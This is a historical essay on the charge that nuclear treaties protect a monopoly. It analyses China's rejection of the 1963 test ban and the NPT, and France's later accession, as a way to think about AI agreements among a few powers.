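# Charges of nuclear monopoly and "nuclear apartheid", from China in 1963 to India in 1998, and what they imply for AI agreements among a few

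## What the nuclear treaties allowed and whom they bound

Nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. The best-known agreements to limit these weapons began with the states that had built them first, and governments outside that group have often responded with the monopoly charge, which is that such agreements protect the advantage of those who already have the weapons. China made this charge in 1963, when it called a ban on nuclear tests a fraud, and an Indian official made it in 1998, when he defended his country's tests as an answer to "nuclear apartheid". Critics now make it against restrictions on advanced AI and against proposed agreements among the few companies or governments able to build the strongest systems.

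The charge that a treaty is unequal can be accurate and still explain little about why a government stayed out. The government may have objected to the inequality, or it may have decided on other grounds and found the inequality useful. Judging which is true requires knowing the terms of the partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which are unequal in quite different ways.

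### The partial test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban in Moscow on 5 August 1963. They had spent nearly five years trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the dispute through declassified American papers. Seismographs could not always tell an underground blast from an earthquake, so the American and British governments asked for eight to ten visits a year to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government would allow two or three. The three governments settled for a ban on tests everywhere except underground.

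Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963), as published by the Centre for International Law, bans parties from carrying out a nuclear weapon test, "or any other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to test in those environments. They may carry out underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses their borders. The treaty does not limit the number of weapons or ban making them, deploying them or giving them to an ally. Any state may join, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 125 parties in 2017.

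The rule was the same for everyone, but some states had tested far more than others before it took effect. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 300 American explosions, 221 Soviet, 23 British and 6 French by the end of 1962. China did not test until October 1964.

A state that had already run hundreds of tests could move its testing underground without serious harm to its weapons programme, and the White House was told so two years before the treaty. In a secret 1961 memo, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, President Kennedy's science adviser reported an expert panel's conclusion that a restriction to underground tests would not seriously impair American weapons development, though some tests would be harder and more expensive. New strategic warheads could presumably be tested underground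 at reduced yield. Open-air tests would teach more about how explosions affect communications or missile defences, but the panel did not think any American weapon system critically needed that knowledge yet.

A country new to nuclear testing had no such results to draw on. It would have to test underground from the start and learn to contain the explosions, which even the Americans had not mastered. Wiesner recalled a 1958 test, Blanca, that broke the surface and released several per cent of its fission products into the air, and a test in September 1961 had leaked gas through fissures. Once the treaty was in force, a leak that drifted across a border violated it.

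The papers that Burr and Montford summarise show that some American officials saw the advantage. In 1958 Philip Farley of the State Department guessed that the Soviets regarded a test ban as a way to stop, or at least inhibit, a fourth nuclear power without giving up much. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy in mid-1962 that even a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead. He added that a ban only on atmospheric tests would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. In February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered a withdrawal clause that would take effect only after two or three years. The delay would give France time to "finish testing before the Chinese really got started".

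Some evidence counts against the monopoly charge. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only tests in every environment could keep the United States ahead, so they thought a ban meant giving something up. Fear of fallout was also real, and the end of open-air testing by the three powers was a public health success. The ban did not shut out newcomers either, since India, Pakistan and North Korea have conducted all their tests underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. That is close to the monopoly charge, without the claim of intent. From 1964 onward, the United States and the Soviet Union together set off another 1,177 explosions, more than twice as many as before 1963.

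### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its parties into two classes with different duties. Article IX, as published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China exploded its first device a little over two years before the cut-off, while India did so in 1974, seven years after it. No later test can move a state from one class to the other. India, Pakistan and Israel are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, whatever weapons they hold, and could join only by giving those weapons up.

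Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. It does not bar nuclear-weapon states from helping one another make them. Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".

Those last words close what would have been a large loophole. In the 1960s governments took seriously the idea of using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or opening mines, and American officials discussed digging a new Panama Canal this way. Nobody can tell a device built for such a blast from a weapon. Article V therefore promises non-nuclear-weapon states a share in any benefits of peaceful explosions, at a price that excludes research costs, without their owning the explosives.

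Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept them, on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article also affects states that never signed, because no party may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. Exporting states later added their own rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

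In exchange, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Articles IV and VI. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. It specifies no quantities, and the right covers only activities that conform to Articles I and II. That condition is hard to apply because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

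Article VI is the only article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that deals with the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. It commits all parties, including these five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no numerical limits or deadline and provides for no inspections. In 1996 the International Court of Justice interpreted it more strongly, as a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but it didn't set a date either.

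Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. It must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. The partial test ban has almost the same exit clause but doesn't require an explanation. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 2003. Iran may follow. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were discussing withdrawal in mid-November 2026. Ten days later one of them, Azizi, told RIA Novosti that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leaders (*Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

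The same article gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. After that, non-nuclear-weapon states dissatisfied with progress on disarmament could no longer apply pressure by holding out for a shorter term.

### Four complaints in one word

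"Monopoly" runs together four complaints, and a remedy for one may leave the others where they were.

The plainest inequality is that some states have nuclear weapons and others do not. Neither treaty created it, and only disarmament or the spread of the weapons to every state can end it.

Unequal obligations come from a treaty's rules, regardless of the parties' arsenals. Diplomats distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to more states, from vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals. The NPT forbids horizontal proliferation but leaves vertical proliferation to good-faith talks, and it requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The partial test ban is harder to criticize on these grounds because it imposes the same duties on every party, so a critic can object only to their effect. A government might accept unequal possession for decades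 and still refuse to sign a treaty that makes it law.

Unequal security is a separate issue and concerns the risk a state takes by complying. Under the same article, renouncing the bomb is a modest risk for a country with a nuclear-armed ally and a larger one for a country with a nuclear-armed rival and no such ally. The NPT contains no security assurance, meaning a promise to help a state threatened with nuclear weapons or not to use them against it. Governments addressed such assurances in a Security Council resolution, which *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) lists as a document separate from the treaty.

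The complaint persists. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Iran and some other states protested that the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted that the final document include a line that Iran could never seek such weapons. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

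The last complaint is about exclusion from making the rules. Three governments drafted the partial test ban, and each can block any amendment. The United States and the Soviet Union, as co-chairmen of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, submitted a draft NPT to the committee on 24 August 1967. The National Security Archive's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* records that American embassies then took the draft to governments around the world and asked for their support. Any amendment to the NPT needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states and of every party on the IAEA's board. Still, the exclusion was less complete than in 1963. The Geneva committee included eight non-aligned states, and the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Including the other states in the drafting would answer this complaint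 even if the resulting rules were just as unequal.

### Cause, justification or bargaining position

Any complaint a state makes can play three roles in its policy. It is a cause if the state would have acted differently under an equal agreement. It is a justification if the state uses it to defend a decision it had already made. It is a bargaining position if the state would drop it in exchange for a concession, which need not be equal treatment. A complaint can play more than one role, and its role can change when the government changes.

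Private papers are the most direct evidence of why a government made a decision. Often their dates are enough to rule out a treaty as the cause, because the decision came first. But archives open late and unevenly, and officials sometimes repeat the public line to one another. It also matters whose papers they are, since the American documents on the test ban give some support to China's accusation but are not evidence of why China refused to sign.

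Another test is whether the state changes its behaviour when the inequality shrinks. It should if the inequality was the cause. If the complaint was a justification, the state will tend to find a new objection. A state that was using the complaint to bargain will also change its behaviour, but it will do so even for concessions that leave the inequality untouched. The test is hard to apply because other things usually change at the same time. A concession may come in the same year as a new government or the end of a rivalry.

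More than 180 states are bound by Articles II and III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, and very few have gone on to build a bomb. The complaint that the treaty is unequal may have contributed in those few cases, but it cannot have been sufficient, because many states shared it and did not build one. Something else must separate the few from the rest, perhaps a dangerous neighbour or a capable laboratory.

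In an invented case, three towns on a lake own motor trawlers and agree, to protect the fish, that no other town may buy one. The town of Orrin denounces this as a monopoly and orders a trawler. According to its council minutes, Orrin had voted a year before the agreement to buy one, after boats from across the bay began crowding its own off the best water. When the three towns later scrap half their trawlers, Orrin keeps its order and starts objecting to the harbour fees. Two other towns without trawlers had made the same complaint about monopoly, but they had no rival on their water and bought nothing. This suggests that Orrin used the complaint to justify a purchase it wanted for other reasons, although the agreement was as unequal as Orrin said.

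Suppose instead that the minutes record a plan to cancel the order in return for a cheap loan to the town's cannery. If Orrin cancels when the loan arrives, while every trawler is still on the lake, then it was bargaining. We would have good reason to think the inequality was the cause only if Orrin had cancelled when the trawlers were scrapped, with no loan on offer and its rival still across the bay.

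## China's rejection of the 1963 test ban

American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled the partial test ban in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Six days later, before the foreign ministers had signed it, the Chinese government publicly refused to join. China had no nuclear weapons yet and had not taken part in the talks. The Soviet Union was its ally, but the United States recognised the rival government on Taiwan as the government of China.

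### The argument of 31 July

The Chinese government's statement called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". *News from the Mainland* (1963), in the *Taiwan Review*, a Taiwanese magazine hostile to that government, printed long extracts from the statement.

The treaty did not stop the three powers from making, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons, or from testing them underground. The Chinese government argued that the treaty made all of this legal by separating tests from the weapons themselves.

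The claim that the treaty "legalises" what it does not ban is weak as a point of law, since a ban on one activity does not license the others. The Soviet government replied on 21 August that the United States had been free to do these things before the treaty, so nothing had changed, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, made the point better on 5 September, in a talk to visitors from a Kenyan nationalist party recorded in the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He said that people all over the world used to oppose American stockpiling and testing, but governments that signed could no longer do so. He added that the United States had already run three underground tests since the signing, and the Soviet Union had said nothing. On this reading, the treaty "legalises"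 these activities in the sense that governments that signed it have given up their standing to object.

The next step in the argument is that the treaty binds countries without nuclear weapons. Zhou overstated this too when he told the Kenyans that countries that signed had no right to possess nuclear weapons. The treaty had only made it harder for them to test a first bomb.

Zhou's claim about the timing was better supported. He said the powers had given up open-air tests because they already had the essential data, and Kennedy's science adviser had secretly reported much the same conclusion two years earlier. Zhou did exaggerate the number of American tests. In November 1964 he told the British trade minister, Douglas Jay, that the United States had carried out almost four hundred atmospheric tests, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister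 President of the Board* (1964). That is more than all American tests of every kind by the end of 1962, but the exaggeration hardly affects the comparison with China, which had carried out no tests by the end of 1963.

The Chinese government concluded from these two steps that states without nuclear weapons, which had now promised not to test any in the open air, would still face states that had them. China had particular reasons to care. *China, Rusia y la bomba atómica*, by the Spanish scholar Luis García Arias, draws on a 1956 article in *Life* magazine to list three occasions in 1953 and 1954 when the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened China with atomic bombing. The threats concerned the Korean armistice talks, Indochina and Taiwan.

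Zhou also complained that the United States could still pass France the data it would otherwise get from testing, and that Washington was planning a "multilateral force" that would give its NATO allies a share in nuclear weapons. He read the treaty correctly on this point. When a reporter asked whether the treaty would let the United States give France nuclear weapons or secrets, the State Department spokesman would say only that the treaty dealt with testing, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, held by Papers Past.

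A small country therefore had two choices, as Zhou described them to the Kenyans. It could sign and bind itself, or it could refuse, remain open to nuclear blackmail and be called a warmonger. The charge of warmongering mattered because a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out of it, so the three powers could use the test ban against China only to make its bomb look disreputable.

### Total prohibition and four first measures

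The Chinese government proposed its own plan in the same statement, and on 2 August Zhou sent it to every head of government. Under the plan, as set out in Zhou's *Letter to All Government Heads* (1963), all countries would declare that they will prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". They would stop using, making, testing, stockpiling, exporting and importing them, destroy existing weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, and close every establishment that researches, tests or manufactures nuclear weapons.

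Four measures would come first:

1. Governments would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home all nuclear weapons kept abroad.
2. They would set up nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and the Asian and Pacific region. The last would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
3. They would neither export nor import nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them.
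4. They would end all nuclear tests, including those underground.

A conference of all the world's heads of government would discuss both the final goal and the four measures.

On paper, the plan was less one-sided than its critics made out. Some of its terms would have changed little for China, which had no nuclear bases abroad to dismantle and was no longer getting Soviet help with its bomb that a ban on trading weapons data could cut off. But a nuclear-free zone that included China, and a ban on all tests, would have ended the Chinese bomb programme if everyone had accepted them.

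China's plan also had very little chance of being accepted, so China risked little by proposing it, whatever its terms. One of its preliminary steps was a nuclear-free zone that included both the United States and the Soviet Union, which would have come close to disarming them. The plan had no provision for inspection, and disagreement over inspection had just prevented a much narrower measure, a ban on underground tests. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) noted that American officials called the plan too sweeping and unrealistic to have much chance of serious consideration. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, retorted that only American imperialism and its collaborators feared it.

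### Who decides which states are responsible

China and the United States had no embassies in each other's capitals, so their ambassadors to Poland met from time to time in Warsaw. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) gives the American account of the 116th meeting, on 7 August. The meeting lasted more than three and a half hours, and the American ambassador, John Cabot, thought it was the longest in over four years. He found his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, more emotional than usual.

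Wang repeated the monopoly charge and criticized a speech of 26 July in which Kennedy had warned of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". Wang asked who had made the American president a judge of other countries, and said Kennedy spoke in the tone of a "world overlord". He also asked how a few nuclear powers could take charge of a matter that affected all of humanity, and said that no major international question could any longer be settled without China.

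Kennedy had not named any country in that sentence, but at a press conference on 1 August he had said that China's government was "determined on war" and that a nuclear-armed China could create the most dangerous situation since 1945. Wang could reasonably connect the two remarks. Any argument for letting some states keep a weapon and denying it to others relies heavily on the distinction between responsible and irresponsible states, and in this case the people drawing that distinction had the weapon.

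Cabot had instructions to urge China to reconsider. He expressed regret at the rejection, pointed out how many states had already accepted the treaty and described it as a first step. He said that general disarmament was also American policy but was impossible without verification. Wang answered that people wanted to prevent nuclear war and destroy nuclear weapons altogether, not to prevent their spread.

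Wang also brought a draft joint announcement. The two governments would propose the Asian and Pacific nuclear-free zone, and the United States would withdraw all its military bases, nuclear or otherwise, from the areas around China. He specified fortifications on Guam, units with nuclear weapons in South Korea and Taiwan, and carriers and submarines in the Pacific. Cabot had expected the next meeting in October, but Wang pressed for an earlier date to get an answer, and they settled on 11 September. This is some evidence that the proposal was not only meant for publicity. However, the draft did not offer Chinese acceptance of the test ban in return.

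In 1964 Zhou again raised the issue of exclusion with Jay, the part of the complaint that an invitation could have resolved. He said three governments had presented everyone else with a fait accompli and forced them to sign, which was "power politics, not international equality". He wanted countries without nuclear weapons at the conference because only they would press the nuclear states to promise not to use their weapons. He also wanted the conference held outside the United Nations, where Taiwan's government held China's seat.

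He also noticed, with some amusement, that people had begun inviting China to disarmament talks as soon as it tested a bomb. On 27 October 1964, eleven days after the test, a State Department spokesman said that Washington would not mind if the other members invited China to the disarmament conference in Geneva, according to *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an article in *The China Quarterly*.

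### The quarrel with Moscow

China directed much of its anger at its ally, the Soviet Union. The two governments had signed an agreement on "new technology for national defence" on 15 October 1957. In a statement of 15 August 1963, the Chinese government revealed its version of the terms, under which the Soviet Union was to supply a sample atomic bomb and technical data on how to make one. China said the Soviet government tore up the agreement on 20 June 1959 as a gift to the Americans before Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited President Eisenhower that September.

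Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, assessed this story within weeks in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963). He noted that the Soviet government had not denied it but had complained that China was publishing military secrets. Khrushchev had already admitted in private talks to giving China limited help at an early stage. Hughes doubted that Moscow had ever meant to give much. Less than a month before signing the 1957 agreement, it had proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers should not put their weapons at the disposal of other states.

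The memorandum also shows that China had objected to this kind of treaty well before it saw the text. In August 1962 the Soviet government told Beijing of an American proposal against the spread of nuclear weapons. China sent three protests, in September and October 1962 and June 1963. It wrote that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty that aimed to deprive the Chinese people of their right to resist American nuclear threats.

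China could also quote the Soviet government against itself. In August 1962 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Vasily Kuznetsov, had rejected a Western proposal for a partial ban because it would "legalise" underground tests and give the West a one-sided military advantage. The first step of the Chinese argument was nearly word for word the same. The Soviet government replied on 3 August 1963 that science and technology were developing fast, and what was unacceptable yesterday might be useful today. This is a poor answer, since the treaty was so similar to the proposal Kuznetsov had turned down.

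The rest of the Soviet case was stronger. The Soviet government argued that China did not need a bomb because Soviet nuclear weapons already protected every socialist country. It also argued that China could not afford one, since two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy, and that they would draw more American weapons onto Chinese targets. Moscow also said that if it armed China, it could hardly object when Washington armed West Germany.

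In August 1963, officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union protected China. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima on 5 August, a Soviet delegate said that his country had saved China from attack more than once, and the Chinese delegate replied that China could not trust such protection. A week later Zhou told Pakistan's ambassador, N. A. M. Raza, that an American attack on China would bring the Sino-Soviet alliance into effect whatever Khrushchev wanted (Wilson Center, *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi*, 1963). Zhou may have meant it, or he may not have wanted a friendly government to think China was alone. But a promise of protection is worth less once the protector attaches conditions. On 21 August the Soviet government wrote that more nuclear states would add nothing to the socialist camp's defence provided that the camp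 stayed united, and Hughes took this as an implied threat to withdraw Soviet protection.

On 6 September, Khrushchev rejected his officials' draft reply to China, according to *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev (Concerning a Statement of China)*. He said it read like a quarrel between merchants selling rotten fish and told the officials to argue on principle. In the version published on 21 September, *A Reply to Peking* (1963), the Soviet Government promised not to trade abuse for abuse, but then mocked the "Peking giants" and their "treachery and hypocrisy".

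The Soviet government argued that the treaty put identical obligations on every party and left the Soviet Union as free as the United States to test underground. It also noted that China's disarmament programme repeated earlier Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently dismissed as illusions. In September 1958 Mao Zedong had said that China need not make expensive nuclear weapons, given Soviet success with them. But the 1957 agreement was still in force then, so Mao expected a sample bomb from the Soviet Union and had less reason to sound worried.

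The Soviet government also claimed that China had said it was ready to work for a hundred years to get the bomb. García Arias gives a different version of the statement, in which China said that even if it could not make a bomb in a hundred years, it would not crawl to the Soviet leaders or kneel to the Americans.

### How other governments answered

The Soviet government counted more than ninety signatories to the test ban by 21 September, less than seven weeks after the signing. They included most of the newly independent countries of Asia and Africa for which China said it spoke. North Korea, North Vietnam and Albania took China's side. France also stayed out, for its own reasons.

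Pakistan's answer is the most revealing, because Pakistan was friendly to China and shared its hostility to India. On 12 August Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, asked Raza to keep Pakistan out of the treaty or, failing that, to have it sign with conditions. Raza replied that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. Pakistan would sign and issue a statement calling for a ban on underground tests, a halt to the spread of nuclear weapons and, in time, their destruction. Without these measures, the treaty would become "empty and worthless". Pakistan had even agreed to sign in Moscow on behalf of the Philippines, which had no relations with the Soviet Union. Pakistan's government was still considering Zhou's proposal for a world conference.

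Pakistan planned to criticise the treaty while joining it, a position Chen Yi called "rather good". That plan undercuts Zhou's claim that signatories would have to keep quiet.

Others received the treaty more favourably than China did. In a United Nations debate that autumn, recorded in *Question of general and complete disarmament*, the Nigerian delegate, Okilo, counted the treaty among the first tentative steps towards general disarmament. The Afro-Asian Solidarity Organisation, a body of political movements, passed a resolution approving the treaty at a meeting in Nicosia. According to the Soviet account, the Chinese delegates lobbied against the resolution but did not dare to vote against it.

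At their summit in Cairo in October 1964, days before China's first test, the non-aligned governments declared themselves ready not to produce, acquire or test nuclear weapons. They called on all countries to do the same, including those that had not joined the Moscow treaty, which clearly included China although they did not name it.

Most of these states had no bomb programme and gave up almost nothing by signing. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence that they thought the treaty fair, and Pakistan plainly had doubts. But the signatures do show that a government could see the inequality, want total disarmament and still join. Unlike these states, China had a nuclear-armed adversary on its coast and was well on the way to a bomb.

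### Which decision the treaty could have caused

China made two decisions, to build a bomb and to stay out of the test ban, and the monopoly charge bears on them differently.

The 1963 treaty cannot have caused China's pursuit of the bomb. García Arias dates Chinese pressure on Moscow for help with atomic bombs to 1955 at the latest, and Chen Yi told German journalists in May 1958, more than five years before the treaty, that China would make them. Hughes judged in September 1963 that the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme and only brought Beijing some blame for pursuing it.

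The bomb programme is enough to explain the second decision. China tested its first device in the atmosphere, which the treaty forbids. Chen Yi told Raza, "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us," and his claim has some merit. Hughes thought that Moscow was using the treaty to isolate China politically. He also reported that in talks that July, Khrushchev agreed when someone expressed the hope of controlling armaments more fully before China acquired nuclear weapons.

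The freedom to test underground was probably not what kept China out of the test ban. The article in *The China Quarterly* cites a *People's Daily* editorial of 22 November 1964, which said that China would not join any planned test-ban treaty, even one that covered underground tests. Sixteen months earlier, an end to all tests had been one of China's own four first measures. A defender of China could reply that a complete test ban would still have left the other powers with large arsenals, and that only a total prohibition of nuclear weapons would have been equal. That is true, but nobody was offering total prohibition, so Beijing never had to show what it would do.

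China gained another reason to object after it had already refused to sign. Taiwan's government joined the treaty on 23 August 1963, and a week later *People's Daily* wrote that signing would have led China into a "two Chinas" trap by treating both governments as legitimate. This was a real problem for Beijing, but it had nothing to do with nuclear inequality and arose too late to explain the statement of 31 July.

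Indian officials had little doubt that China's disarmament proposals were tactical. In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, a confidential foreign ministry paper circulated on 1 January 1964, Sinha wrote that Beijing had called for nuclear-free zones since 1958 to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea while China was still too weak to answer them, and that it had given these calls little publicity at home. In Sinha's view, the radical plan of July 1963 was also meant to create a "popular justification" for a Chinese bomb once others had rejected the plan.

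India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and was not a neutral observer. Sinha's best evidence, however, is a letter that the Chinese Communist Party sent to its Soviet counterpart on 14 June 1963, six weeks before the counter-proposal. The party wrote that it made disarmament proposals because they were necessary to "expose and combat" the imperialists' preparations for war, and that anyone who regarded disarmament as the fundamental road to peace was deceiving the people. It added that struggle might force the imperialists into some kind of agreement. Even so, the letter makes it hard to see the July plan as mainly an offer.

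Sinha also cited an interview that Chen Yi gave to Japanese journalists in October 1963. Chen said that, apart from defence, China wanted nuclear weapons because they were "a mark of a first-class power". In a news agency report of the same interview, printed in the *Press* as *Bomb for China* (1963), Chen answered a Soviet taunt that the Chinese did not have enough trousers. He said that China must have modern weapons even if it had to go without trousers, and that without such weapons it would remain a second- or third-class nation.

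This is also a complaint about inequality, but Chen wanted to remedy it by raising China's status, which a ban that applied equally to everyone would not have done.

Some of the private evidence favours the Chinese government. In the talk with Raza, Chen and Zhou made the same case against a Soviet-American monopoly that they were making in public, and added that they feared Washington would arm India with nuclear weapons. They seem to have believed what they said. The American threats of the 1950s were real, and combined with unequal possession they may well have been a reason for China to start building a bomb. China made that decision years before the treaty, so the treaty was not a reason for it. There is also little sign that China was bargaining, since its officials did not name a concession, either in Warsaw or to Raza, that would have brought it into the test ban. The charge against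 the treaty served mainly to justify the decision to build a bomb.

### The charge on the day of the test

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, repeated the previous year's charge that the test ban treaty was a "big fraud" that protected the nuclear monopoly and tied other countries' hands. It added that the United States had since run several dozen more underground tests, was stationing nuclear submarines in Japan and had others, armed with Polaris missiles, in the Taiwan Strait.

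The Chinese government, which had cited the nuclear monopoly in 1963 as a reason to reject the test ban treaty, now said that one purpose of its bomb was to break that monopoly. It wrote that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had accepted total prohibition, but that American resistance had "forced" China to develop them. This explanation does not fit the dates well, because Chinese leaders were committed to a bomb years before they circulated their plan for prohibition in July 1963.

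The government also argued that a Chinese bomb would help to abolish nuclear weapons. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it wrote of the nuclear powers. Once their opponents had it too, it reasoned, blackmail would stop working and total prohibition would become more likely. To show that its intentions were defensive, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a promise none of the three treaty powers had made.

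China again proposed a summit of all the world's governments. This time, the first step would be for the nuclear powers, and states that might soon join them, to promise not to use nuclear weapons against one another or anyone else. The new proposal dropped the four measures of 1963. One of them had been an end to all nuclear tests, and China now had its own tests to conduct.

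## How China and France joined the treaties they had rejected

China and France refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years, complaining that it protected a monopoly, even though it counted them among its five nuclear-weapon states. Both joined in 1992. They never joined the partial test ban, but in 1996 they signed its successor, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it.

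### De Gaulle's objections and the French promise

Charles de Gaulle, the French president, rejected the partial test ban on 29 July 1963, two days before the Chinese government did. France had tested its first bomb in February 1960 and was still building an arsenal. As Time's *Cold War* reported, de Gaulle told a press conference that the treaty would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, and that only complete disarmament could. He said the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", and suggested that four powers meet to discuss practical steps, such as dismantling nuclear delivery systems.

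The Chinese government thought the treaty dangerous, while de Gaulle thought it harmless and irrelevant. By refusing it, both countries remained free to test in the open air, which France did until 1974 and China until 1980.

Kennedy had tried to win de Gaulle over. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, he sent de Gaulle a letter that mentioned possible American nuclear assistance, and he turned down his ambassador's suggestion to make the wording more precise. On 1 August he hinted at the same offer in public but tied it to French co-operation in NATO's nuclear defence, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reported. De Gaulle's only reply had been his press conference. If France had been using its complaint to bargain, it would probably have asked what help was on offer. But the offer was vague and de Gaulle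 already disliked the condition, so his failure to ask is only weak evidence that he was not bargaining.

French diplomats argued against the NPT in private as well as in public. In *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential note dated 3 April, French Foreign Ministry officials wrote that the treaty would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States". They agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was undesirable, but objected mainly that Washington and Moscow were using the treaty to fix the world balance "under their dual control". A French representative also told the Americans that the five nuclear powers, which included France, would become reluctant to disarm further, according to an American record catalogued as *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023).

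In the French Foreign Ministry's *Note on disarmament from the Directorate for Political Affairs* (October 1968), officials also warned that talks on limiting nuclear weapons would condemn forces still under construction, as France's was, without reducing existing arsenals. They opposed two measures that China wanted, nuclear-free zones and pledges not to use nuclear weapons, because neither came with real guarantees.

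On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the UN General Assembly that France would not sign the NPT but would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". France would neither condemn the treaty nor advise others to sign it. The French Foreign Ministry's note *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), written the next month, reported that nobody had reproached France. Ministry officials thought many delegations from states without nuclear weapons agreed with France's arguments but did not dare to voice them.

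The promise required little of France. The British minister Fred Mulley pointed out to Parliament in 1969 that France, as a nuclear power, would not face the restrictions that applied to other states, as Hansard's *Non-Proliferation Treaty* records. France also refused IAEA safeguards on its own facilities, according to an American telegram catalogued as *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), but it could have refused them even as a party to the treaty.

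President François Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991 that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). France had voluntarily kept to the treaty's terms since at least 1976, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991). Claire Tréan wrote in *Le Monde* that signing would place no new constraints on France but should make its statements on disarmament more credible. France signed on 3 August 1992 (*France Signed the NPT*, 1992).

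The treaty treated states as unequally in 1992 as it had in 1968, so greater equality cannot explain why France joined. But the "dual control" of Washington and Moscow was already weakening when Mitterrand made his announcement, and it ended with the Soviet Union in December 1991. If French officials objected mainly to that control, as their private note suggests, their complaint was sincere and had lost most of its force by 1992.

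### China's path from refusal to membership

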